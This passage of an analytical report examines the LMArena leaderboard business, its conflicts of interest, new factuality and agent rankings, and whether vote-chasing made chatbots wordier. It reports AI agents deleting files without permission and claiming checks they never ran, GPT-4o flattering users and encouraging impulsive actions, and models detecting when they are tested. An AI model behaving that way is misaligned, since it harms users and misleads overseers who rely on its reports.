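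In April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 dispute, the organisers announced that they were forming a company. LMArena wrote that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model", but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to speed up their work on new models. Angelopoulos became chief executive. PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) quotes him saying the site had "outgrown an academic project".

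The site had also become expensive to run. The Arena pays the companies whose models answer visitors' questions, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and some of these companies also buy its analyses. Zhang points out in *LMArena*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, that the Arena's bill for using the models grows with its traffic. By January 2026 visitors were having more than 60 million conversations a month. According to Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, most of the first $100 million the company raised was for these costs.

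| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | – |
| December 2025 | – | – | $30 million |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | – |

Unnamed sources gave Bloomberg the first valuation. The company published the December and January figures in a press release (LMArena, 2026). The investment firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

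Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so $100 million means a little over $8 million a month. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, which means the Arena can't count on the same amount next year. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) emphasises this caveat. In January investors valued the company at about 57 times its annualised revenue, and in October at 31 times the June figure. Those valuations only make sense if sales keep growing quickly, but few companies develop leading AI models and can afford to test them heavily.

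Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares the Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences and sells the figures to broadcasters. The comparison also fits because broadcasters, like the AI companies, pay for the numbers they use to promote themselves.

### What a developer buys

LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, the launch announcement for the paid service of the same name, lists detailed evaluations based on visitors' feedback, samples of that feedback, and agreed delivery dates. It gives no prices but offers "flexible pricing" to nonprofits and to developers whose models anyone can download. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), a summary of an interview, adds that customers get separate results for mathematics, coding, following instructions and longer conversations, which the company compares to a "full body scan".

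Each part of the service could also help a developer climb the public leaderboard.

| What the developer gets | How it could raise the public rank |
|---|---|
| Evaluations, including of unreleased models | The developer can release the version that voters liked best |
| Results by type of task | They show where the model loses votes, and so what to train next |
| Samples of prompts and feedback | They show what visitors ask and which answers they prefer |
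| Agreed delivery dates | The developer can fit more rounds of testing in before a launch |

Companies could test unreleased models on the Arena before it had a paid service. The paid service adds detail and a schedule, and the Arena openly sells it as a way to change models. LMArena wrote in its January press release that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models for "production use cases and user preferences". Angelopoulos says the Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human feedback for post-training. A developer that spends part of its training budget at the Arena presumably expects to get a model that people prefer, which is what the public leaderboard measures.

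The Arena itself has shown that training a model on its votes can raise the model's rank. In October 2026 the Arena reported that it had trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, on five million votes from its site, and that the model then rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The same method moved another image generator, Ideogram 4, above every open-source model on the public list.

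That is stronger evidence than Singh and colleagues' training experiment, because people judged the results on the live leaderboard. The five million votes don't fully explain the result, because the training also rewarded images for meeting written criteria. A customer who buys a sample may also get far fewer votes. Images also differ from chat answers, since a picture people like is often all the user wanted.

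Second place on that list is useful for marketing. In August, Microsoft AI titled its launch announcement *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

### The conflict of interest

Zhang says that the Arena's easiest route to lasting profits is to sell services to the companies it ranks, and that this may push it to favour the largest customers.

TechCrunch (2026) suggested a closer tie in March, when it introduced a podcast interview with the founders by asking how they could build a neutral benchmark when the companies they rank "are also their backers". The investors the Arena has named are venture capital firms, the University of California's investment fund and, since October, the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are not among them. TechCrunch may have meant that these companies are customers, or that some of the venture firms also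 own shares in AI companies.

The Arena's main commitment is to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promises to keep a "sizable portion" of battles for public and open-source models. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that the public leaderboard is a charity and that companies can't pay to get on or off it.

These promises cover how the Arena scores a model, but they don't stop a customer from using what it has bought to prepare its next model for the Arena's voters. The Arena would probably reply that this is the point of the service and that everyone gains from models that people prefer. Whether everyone gains depends on how well votes track usefulness, as it did with best-of-N selection.

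The company's other argument is that cheating would be bad business. According to TBPN Digest, selling the top rank even for a nine-figure sum would destroy the value of the whole platform. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a developer offered $100 million for first place, and exposure would make the $3.1 billion company worthless. The owners would lose money on average if the chance of getting caught were higher than about 3%:

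100 million / 3,100 million ≈ 0.03

Many employees would have to keep quiet about such a deal, and rivals watch the list closely, so the real chance is surely higher.

Companies don't seem to have bought their public rankings, either. LMArena named OpenAI as a user of its evaluations in January 2026, but OpenAI had no model near the top of the text leaderboard in August or mid-November.

The argument is weaker against small favours, which are harder to detect and wouldn't ruin the Arena if they came out. The Arena decides how often a model appears in battles, when to retire it, which categories to offer and which version of the ranking visitors see first. It also runs Max, a program that picks a model for each question, which it made the default in ordinary chats in May 2026. An AI company could gain from any of these decisions without the Arena altering any votes. Because customers pay by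 use, an unhappy one can cut its spending at once.

Competition between customers gives some protection against favouritism, because the Arena would risk losing Google's money if it favoured OpenAI. But this doesn't protect a university or a small developer that buys nothing.

Outsiders can check only part of the Arena's work. It publishes its ranking code, but according to Zhang it releases at most 20% of its preference data and keeps the rest for commercial products. The released share may be much lower. In January 2026 LMArena reported 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 published battles. If the two figures are comparable, the share is about 0.3%.

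Scale AI, whose rival leaderboard also ranks models by votes, has a similar conflict of interest, because it sells training data to AI developers. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) promises that Scale will never sell or share data from the past 60 days that comes from the same distribution as its live leaderboard. LMArena's launch announcement for AI Evaluations makes no such promise. A delay would help somewhat on the Arena, where some prompts are repeated word for word a month later. But it wouldn't stop developers from learning what voters like in general, which probably changes little in 60 days.

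### A report that the top models had left

In May 2026, AI Productivity's *Claude Opus, Gemini, and GPT-4 Vanish from Chatbot Arena Leaderboard* reported that several of the best models had disappeared from the Arena or dropped sharply. It theorized that their developers had entered versions tuned for the site and withdrew when the Arena asked for the real ones. It also suggested that the companies might no longer want to pay for the traffic.

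If true, this would have been serious for a business that depends on those companies. But the article gives no source for the disappearances or for either theory, and it still calls the Arena an LMSYS project, a year after the company took over. Its headline names GPT-4, which was three years old by then, and the Arena could have retired it as outdated.

Later records show no lasting withdrawal. In October, the Arena was still adding models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists six Anthropic models, three Google models and one Meta model in the top ten for text in the week of 16 to 22 November. Individual models do drop off the published list, as Claude Opus 4.8 did that week, while the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 stayed on it. A short absence in May is still possible, but there is no good evidence for one.

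### Checking the facts as well as counting votes

The Arena launched a factuality ranking in July 2026. To produce it, the Arena picks battles at random and splits each answer into separate claims. It keeps only claims that a web search could settle, such as "The current US president is 82 years old", and drops those like "the current president is doing a good job". AI search agents then estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true.

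The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a larger gap makes for a clearer win. If p is an answer's average, the result for answer A is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/τ))

Here τ is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as the votes do. A result of 0.7 counts as 70% of a win. If only one answer contains claims that the agents can check, the comparison is a tie if those claims are accurate and a loss for that answer if they aren't. The Arena then calculates the scores that best fit both the votes and the factuality results, with a weight of 25% on factuality.

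Because the method uses an average, it favours cautious answers. An answer with two claims that are each 95% likely to be true scores higher than one with ten claims that average 90%, although the second probably contains about nine true claims. The votes are supposed to offset this, since people tend to reject answers that say very little.

The Arena had checked more than two million claims by the time of the launch. On the text leaderboard, 87% were true and the average answer contained five. If errors were spread evenly and independently, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false one:

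1 − 0.87^5 ≈ 0.50

Errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the real share should be lower but still large. The Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's factuality and its popularity with voters.

As the weight on factuality increased, OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or stayed level, while Google's and Anthropic's fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. The most factual Gemini models were still the 2.5 series, from 2025. OpenAI was the only provider whose main models had steadily become both more popular and more factual.

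The results show no simple bias towards paying customers, because Google uses the Arena's paid service and does worse when factuality counts. Visitors have to switch the factuality ranking on, so the main list, which companies quote, still leaves it out. The Arena's customers have opposing interests in whether it becomes the default, since some of the largest would probably lose points. There is no sign that any of them has asked the Arena to keep the setting optional, and the Arena described the optional setting as a start.

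### Rankings for agents

In June 2026 the Arena opened Agent Arena, which ranks models on tasks that take several steps and often need tools such as web search. People use it mainly for work. In one week the Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research and 8.9% fixing code. The ranking draws on signals such as whether the model used its tools reliably, finished the task and followed corrections.

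The order differs from that of the text list. On 13 August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was first, with a "net improvement" of 12.19%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was second, with 10.86% (Arena, 2026). OpenAI's best model came 18th for text that month. The same table puts the cost per task at $1.78 for the Claude model and $1.38 for OpenAI's. The improvement and cost figures are more useful to a business than a text score, because it can weigh a slightly better result against a 29% higher bill.

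Arena has kept adding leaderboards, so more companies can advertise a first-place ranking. On 22 November, the menu beside its *Coding Index* (2026) listed 20 leaderboards, eight of them for agents.

The Coding Index also labels models. Claude Fable 5.2 was the "Frontier" choice, with a lead of 107 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the "Daily Driver", at a tenth of the price, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was "Efficient", at a hundredth. The labels are useful to buyers, and they also give each of the three competing companies a favorable description.

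### An index of misbehaviour

The Arena Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, measures whether AI agents do what their users intended. It covers 27 models and 90,000 real sessions. The Arena looked for unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. It found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never run.

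Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Voters comparing two answers would have trouble catching these failures, since a false report of success can look just like a true one. The index therefore measures something important that the text leaderboard misses.

It also helped the Arena present itself to investors. The company announced its $200 million round the same day. In the announcement, it argued that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use (quoted in Chinese in IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*). By late November the alignment ranking had a permanent place in the site's menu.

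An alignment score makes the conflict of interest more serious. A slightly wrong text ranking may leave a customer with a chatbot that people like a little less, but a misleading alignment score might lead a company to give an agent access to files it shouldn't touch.

### Which rankings companies quote

Developers seem to have been slower to advertise the new rankings than the old ones. Microsoft's August headline cited the text-to-image list, which ranks pictures by votes. OpenAI has the most to gain from quoting the factuality and alignment results, but claiming to be the most factual would encourage reporters to look for mistakes, and "number one for alignment" needs explaining.

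Since 30 July 2026, the Arena has offered AutoEval, which makes it easier to quote a rank early by estimating a new model's score while votes are still coming in.

They can also quote a different ranking, as Pichai did in October with the Artificial Analysis index. That index depends on the decisions of the people who compile it rather than on the preferences of a website's visitors. Artificial Analysis revised the index twice within days of the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the model moved from fifth place to a shared first. Such revisions may well make an index more accurate, but anyone who read the ranking on launch day would have got a different idea of how good the model was.

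## Whether the chase made chat models longer and more heavily formatted

AI companies study the Arena's votes closely, and voters tend to favour longer answers. In the data of August 2024, a typical difference in length was worth about 43 Arena points. The leaderboard may be one reason chatbots answer simple questions with headings, bullet points and a summary, but the voting data alone doesn't establish that.

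That explanation combines three claims: voters reward length, chat models came to write longer and more heavily formatted answers, and this change happened because companies chased a high rank. The votes support the first claim. Testing the second requires measuring the answers of successive models, and testing the third requires evidence that the Arena, rather than some other pressure, caused the change.

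### Why complaints and Arena logs are poor measures

We can't tell from users' complaints whether chatbots got wordier, because users' standards change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who started voting in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who started in 2023.

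The study covers dissatisfaction in general, not wordiness specifically. But it means that someone who finds chatbots more tiresome than a year ago may just expect more of them.

Arena logs are also a poor way to track answer length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked 40 models that hadn't changed, and only 8 kept a stable length over the period. The most likely cause is a change in the prompts. LMArena saw a substantial increase in coding and hard prompts in its 2025 data, and such prompts usually need longer answers. A fair comparison has to give every model the same questions.

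### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users see only a summary of it or nothing. Token counts often include this reasoning, which makes the text users read seem to have grown much more than it has.

The research group Epoch AI has reported that answers to benchmark questions are getting longer. According to its figures, cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026), average output grew about 2.2-fold a year for models without hidden reasoning and about fivefold for models with it. Reasoning models now produce about eight times as many tokens as the others.

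Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows both kinds of growth. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, it produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmark questions, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by 10 to 20. If the older model used 300 tokens on a question, the newer one would use 600 to 900, or 6,000 to 18,000 with extended thinking, most of them for reasoning.

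A model's reasoning is hard to measure separately from its final answer. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that Gemini models returned reasoning text that was apparently about a third as long as the hidden original and grew in proportion to it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models returned summaries that stayed about the same length however long the models had reasoned. Some models' reasoning token counts were also unreliable.

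Hidden reasoning doesn't seem to gain a model many votes. The Arena lists some Claude models twice, once with a "high" setting and once without. In IT之家's October 2026 ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1504 with the setting and 1498 without, and Opus 4.7 scored 1501 and 1494. With a lead of 6 or 7 points, a model would win about 51% of the votes against its other version. These scores are probably style-controlled, so they leave out any gain from a longer visible answer.

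A company seeking votes would therefore have little reason to increase its models' hidden reasoning tenfold. A more obvious cause of the growth is that reasoning helps with difficult problems. DatologyAI cites an estimate that about half of the leading models' progress on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, coincided with higher spending on running the models.

### Visible answers grew, then shrank at some companies

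*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of visible length. The team tested 76 models on YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Some are unclear messages, such as a bare number, and others are requests for a single fact or one line of code. For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest sufficient answer and counted how many extra characters each model used, excluding hidden reasoning and markdown symbols.

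A model's overall score is the average of its medians for the three kinds of prompt. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered with one word, while Gemini 3 Pro added the diameter and several comparisons. When the prompt was only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, the angle of rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

Newer models were slightly wordier on average. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and score was 0.21. Release date therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in score, and a correlation this large would turn up about 12% of the time if there were no trend.

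OpenAI's models show why a single trend line fits so badly. The table gives the extra characters they wrote.

| Model | Introduced | Overall | Single facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 23 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 51 | 28 | 82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 253 | 63 | 616 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 167 | 49 | 396 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 168 | 84 | 328 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 101 | 9 | 21 |
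| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 87 | 50 | 21 |

The big jump came with GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI introduced that model in late 2023, before Arena ranks became news at model launches, though the test may have used a later update. By GPT-5, the extra text around a line of code had almost disappeared.

Two other studies fit this pattern. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compares models' answers with the target answers in several datasets. The GPT-3 family wrote one to three times the target length, GPT-4 and Llama 2 mostly three to ten times, and Llama 3.1, from 2024, often more than ten times. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) reports the length of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one of its two scenarios, GPT-4.1's median first answer was 1,432 characters long and GPT-5's was between 184 and 385. The small versions' answers also became shorter, from 801 characters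 for GPT-4.1 mini to between 235 and 376 for GPT-5 mini.

In that scenario, GPT-5 gave its shortest answers at the highest reasoning setting and its longest at the lowest, so more hidden reasoning can go with a shorter visible answer.

These results are consistent with Epoch's. The benchmark questions in Epoch's data are often difficult, and a model without hidden reasoning has to work through them in its answer, while YapBench's prompts need no working. So answers to hard questions got longer, but answers to simple ones grew until about 2024 and then got shorter at some companies. A typical Arena prompt probably falls between the two in difficulty.

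There is much less evidence on formatting. YapBench removes markdown symbols before it counts, so a list with twenty bullets scores the same as a paragraph with the same words. The extra text in answers to its coding prompts is a rough substitute, because much of it consists of headings, explanations and repeated code. When asked for the command that displays the status of a Git project ("git status"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a title, a list of what the command shows, sample output and several variations. By this measure, OpenAI's models added far less extra text in late 2025 than in 2024, but that is weak evidence about headers and bold text in ordinary conversation.

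### Evidence that developers tune for votes

The clearest case is the test version of Llama 4, which Meta had optimised for chat and which wrote long, heavily formatted answers. LMArena also said that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences", which is close to saying that they tune for votes.

Researchers have described two ways to bring the Arena into post-training. *Arena Learning* (2024) has models compete offline in a simulated Arena, uses the results to train a model further, and repeats the cycle. *CHARM* (2025) works on reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training so that it learns to give more high-scoring answers. Some reward models overrate particular chat models, and *CHARM* uses Arena scores to correct this.

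CHARM also tests the more direct method of training a reward model on a published set of Arena battles. The reward model's results on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, dropped substantially, and it still overrated the same chat models. So a developer can't simply add the votes to its training data and expect a better product.

None of this proves that tuning for votes makes answers longer. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a second round of training with voters' feedback lengthened one model's median answer eightfold and shortened another's by about 40%. The effect depends on how long a model's answers were before the training. Writing more can greatly help a model that answers in a few words, but may not help one that already writes 500 tokens.

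In Liu's analysis of Arena votes, extra bullet points slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning across all battles. Between evenly matched models, length mattered less, and paragraph structure and bullet points mattered more. A company trying to overtake a close rival would therefore have more reason to reformat its answers than to lengthen them.

Versions of the same model can also do very differently with voters. On Scale AI's rival leaderboard, the chat version of GPT-5.2 shared first place in early 2026, while the version with medium reasoning effort was 11th. GPT-5's chat version was 8th and its medium-effort version 24th. Tuning for conversation clearly raises a model's rank when people vote, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI did it for a leaderboard, since the same tuning would please ChatGPT's subscribers.

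### Preference training came first

Training could make chat models' answers longer even before anyone advertised an Arena rank. Since the first ChatGPT, developers have commonly trained chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer longer answers, or the reward model gives them higher scores, the chat model learns to write more.

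In a paper first published in 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from preference training comes from length alone. They replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. According to DatologyAI's summary, this reproduced most of the apparent gain in helpfulness, with no leaderboard involved.

The dates also suggest that chat models wrote long answers before companies had much reason to chase first place. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Vicuna, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all wrote three to ten times the target length. All three models date from 2023, when first place on the Arena brought little publicity. Vicuna predates the Arena and probably learned to write long answers from the ChatGPT conversations in its training data.

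The chase could still have added to an effect that began earlier. Arena votes are also preference data, from a crowd that likes long answers, and a company that used them to train models or choose between versions would have strengthened its models' existing tendency to write long answers. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because both causes make answers longer.

Some of the length of model answers is unrelated to people's preferences. Borisov and colleagues cite research which found that models write more when they are uncertain, and that these longer answers are often less accurate. When a model hedges and lists every possibility, it may be because it lacks the answer.

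### Automated judges like length even more

Developers also use AI models to judge answers, because this is faster and cheaper than asking people. These judges share the bias toward long answers. In one study that Borisov and colleagues describe, chat models did long calculations for questions whose answers were already in the prompt. GPT-4, as the judge, systematically preferred long answers, even when only the short one was correct.

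AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI model picks the better of two answers, allows a rough comparison with human voters. In 2024 its developers corrected its ranking for length, and according to DatologyAI, the ranking's correlation with the Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena's ranking had no such correction at the time, so the AI model probably favoured length more than the Arena's voters did.

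Tuning a model against an uncorrected judge of this kind would have favoured long answers more strongly than tuning it for the Arena. A developer could also run the automated test as often as it liked, without waiting for people to vote. Tuning for automated tests could therefore have made chatbots wordy by itself, even if it looked as if developers were chasing Arena votes.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

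Companies can also collect votes from their own customers. After a failed update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI described in unusual detail how this can go wrong.

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, it trained the model by scoring its answers on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users.

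For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment is that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

The tests before launch looked good. OpenAI compared the new model with the old one among a small number of users, looking at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users.

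OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

This is much like what critics say the Arena does to chat models. People react to an answer immediately, and the developer trains the model toward whatever they liked and releases the version that wins the comparison. But here the votes came from ChatGPT's own users, and neither of OpenAI's accounts of what happened mentions the Arena. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, the company had far more feedback of its own than any public website could provide, and stronger commercial reasons to act on it.

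The GPT-4o case is about flattery, and OpenAI doesn't mention the length of answers. It shows that private ratings can distort a model's behaviour, but not that they made models wordy. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI consulted Arena scores for other versions of GPT-4o.

### Did answers change when the ranking did?

If companies lengthened their models' answers mainly to rank higher on the Arena, they should have had less reason to do so after May 2025, when style control became the default. YapBench includes models from before and after the change.

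| Company | Earlier model | Extra characters | Later model | Extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 168 ±20 | GPT-5.2 | 87 ±17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 ±98 | Gemini 3 Pro | 226 ±63 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 327 ±87 | Gemini 3 Flash | 339 ±50 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 ±25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 ±39 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 401 ±25 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 333 ±27 |

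Answers became shorter in three of the five pairs, became longer in one and hardly changed in the other. The shorter answers from OpenAI and Google's Pro models fit the Arena explanation, since both companies had advertised their ranks. But Google's Flash models don't fit it, and OpenAI's answers had started getting shorter well before the default changed.

Cost could explain the falls equally well. A company that runs its own models pays for every token they write, so its bill grows as more people use them. DatologyAI points out that companies that keep their models' weights private tend to have the models that use the fewest tokens, and suggests this is because those companies pay to run the models.

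After the style-adjusted ranking became the default, a company still had reason to train its models to write long answers if it cared about its unadjusted rank or about users with tastes like those of Arena voters. LMArena found the effects of style on votes "fairly stable" over time.

The data on formatting cover too short a period. LMArena's 140,000 published battles include token and markdown counts for the answers, so anyone can compare how heavily the models formatted them. But the battles end in July 2025, and most models in the set must have finished training before the default changed or very soon after.

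### Companies that advertise the rank, and companies that don't

Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta have all cited Arena results in a launch text or to investors. If the chase made models wordy, these companies' models should be wordier than other companies' models. The table shows each company's median YapBench score, counting a model's reasoning and ordinary modes as separate entries.

| Company | Entries | Median extra characters |
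|---|---|---|
| xAI | 4 | 112 |
| OpenAI | 21 | 116 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 282 |
| Google | 10 | 304 |
| Meta | 4 | 329 |
| Mistral | 4 | 417 |

Companies that chased first place don't clearly give longer answers than those that didn't, and OpenAI and xAI even have the shortest answers. Among the large American companies, Anthropic is the closest to a comparison group, because mostly developers and the press, rather than the company itself, celebrated Claude's first place in 2024. Its models are about as wordy as Google's.

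Olmo, a family of models from the nonprofit institute Ai2, is another useful comparison because a nonprofit has less to gain from a high rank. Its two models wrote 269 and 531 extra characters, as much as many commercial models. Amazon tested seven private variants on the Arena in early 2025, and its two entries wrote 788 and 896 extra characters. That would fit the Arena explanation, but both entries are the same model in different modes.

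Models from the same company can differ more than models from different companies. The Chinese developer Z.ai had the wordiest of all 76 models, GLM-4.5, with 1,427 extra characters. Its later GLM-4.7 came fourth from the top, with 66. A developer can evidently change how wordy its models are quickly if it wants to.

This comparison would miss a company that makes its answers long only for the Arena's voters. YapBench tests the models that developers can buy or download, without a system prompt, and a company may enter a different version on the Arena or add a prompt that makes the model chattier. This matters for Meta in particular, because the Llama 4 Maverick in the test, with 343 extra characters, is the downloadable version and not the one that came second on the Arena. However, if a company gives long answers only on the Arena, its customers don't receive them.

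### The Claude models in first place

On 21 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Arena's text leaderboard with 1508 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1504 and Opus 4.7 with 1502, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr News (2026). Four of the top six models were Anthropic's. If these models write short answers, a model doesn't need to write long ones to take first place.

The most closely related model in YapBench is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It ranked 11th of 76 for brevity, with 97 extra characters overall, only 23 around a line of code, and 218 in reply to unclear messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few weeks earlier, wrote almost three times as much overall, so the length of one Claude model's answers doesn't reliably predict the length of the next one's. The leaders of August 2026 were probably also fairly terse, but that isn't certain.

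In early 2026, Opus 4.5's two modes ranked second and third with voters on Scale AI's leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes more than five times as much extra text as Opus 4.5 on YapBench, shared third place. Voters liked the terse model and the wordy one about equally, at least after any adjustment for style.

That adjustment limits what we can learn about the past from the Claude models. The Arena's main ranking no longer penalises brevity, so a terse model in first place in 2026 may mean that length never mattered much to the leading companies, or that it mattered until the Arena changed the rules. Claude's rise under style control in August 2024 suggests that brevity lowered Anthropic's ranking under the old rules. Anthropic apparently accepted the lower ranking for a time.

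### Telling models to write less

Developers can reduce length and formatting through training or, more quickly, with instructions. OpenAI, for example, used the system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery within days. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude 4 in its apps, from May 2025, told the model not to use lists in casual conversation, which suggests that it tended to use them there.

Such an instruction applies only in the company's own app, so the same model can be plainer there than elsewhere. Developers who use the model through an API, and visitors to the Arena, may get the style it learned in training, unless the company supplies a prompt there too.

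Training can make a model's answers shorter by default. DatologyAI, which sells data selection to AI developers, trained small models that answer questions about images on short, correct examples. These models averaged about 30 tokens an answer, while Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, averaged 1,284. DatologyAI's largest model was right 69.1% of the time, and Qwen3.5-4B was right 70.4% of the time. DatologyAI has an interest in this result, and questions about images often have short answers, but the result suggests that much of the text in long answers adds very little accuracy.

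### A grade for each claim

There is strong evidence that voters prefer longer responses, but it is unclear how much of this preference is for length itself and how much is for the better content that often comes with it.

The evidence that chat models began to write more is strong for total output on difficult problems, where hidden reasoning accounts for most of the growth. It is moderate for visible answers to simple questions between 2023 and 2024, but after that the answers from OpenAI's main models did not get longer. The evidence that formatting became heavier is weak, because hardly anyone has counted headers, lists and bold text across successive models.

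There is good evidence that the Arena caused the change in one model, the test version of Llama 4, but only weak evidence that it did so across the industry. Preference training, automated judges and companies' own users also encouraged longer, more heavily formatted answers, and preference training, at least, did so before the rank was worth advertising. The Arena probably contributed between early 2024 and May 2025, when long answers still raised a company's main rank. How much it contributed is unknown, and the differences between companies don't suggest it was the main cause.

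## What happens when a whole industry pursues one proxy

If one developer tunes its model too hard for votes, its customers can switch to a competitor. Switching helps them less when the competitors are tuning for the same votes. Publicity goes to the model in first place, so a company that stops tuning for votes while others continue risks falling behind, even if it is right that votes are a poor measure of quality.

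Outsiders have also bet millions of dollars on Arena results in prediction markets, according to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a conference talk by Nick Heiner.

### A race between two companies

An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard for one company to stop tuning its models for voters while its rivals continue. Two companies have equally good models. First place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and tuning a model for voters costs 2.

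If neither company tunes, each has a 50% chance of first place and can expect 5. If only one tunes, it is certain to win and keeps 8 after paying for the tuning. If both tune, each again has a 50% chance but can expect only 3, because both have paid for tuning. The last two columns show the same choice under a corrected ranking, where a company that tunes alone wins only 60% of the time.

| Company's choice | Plain ranking, rival doesn't tune | Plain ranking, rival tunes | Corrected ranking, rival doesn't tune | Corrected ranking, rival tunes |
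|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't tune | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Tune | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Under the plain ranking, each company does better by tuning, whatever its rival does. Both therefore tune and end up with 3 each, when they could have had 5 each if neither tuned. Under the corrected ranking, each does better by not tuning, again whatever its rival does.

Tuning pays when:

increase in the chance of winning × value of first place > cost of tuning

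With the plain ranking, the race would also end if tuning cost more than 5 or if first place were worth less than 4. But if first place became worth more than 20, companies would again gain from tuning, even with the corrected ranking.

### Why the race may never settle

In the illustration, a company either tunes or doesn't, so the race ends once both have tuned. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model companies that choose how much to tune. Each model has a fixed underlying ability, and its developer can pay for training that raises the model's score on one test. If moving up a place is worth more than it costs to overtake the model above, there is no stable outcome in which every company has settled on an amount.

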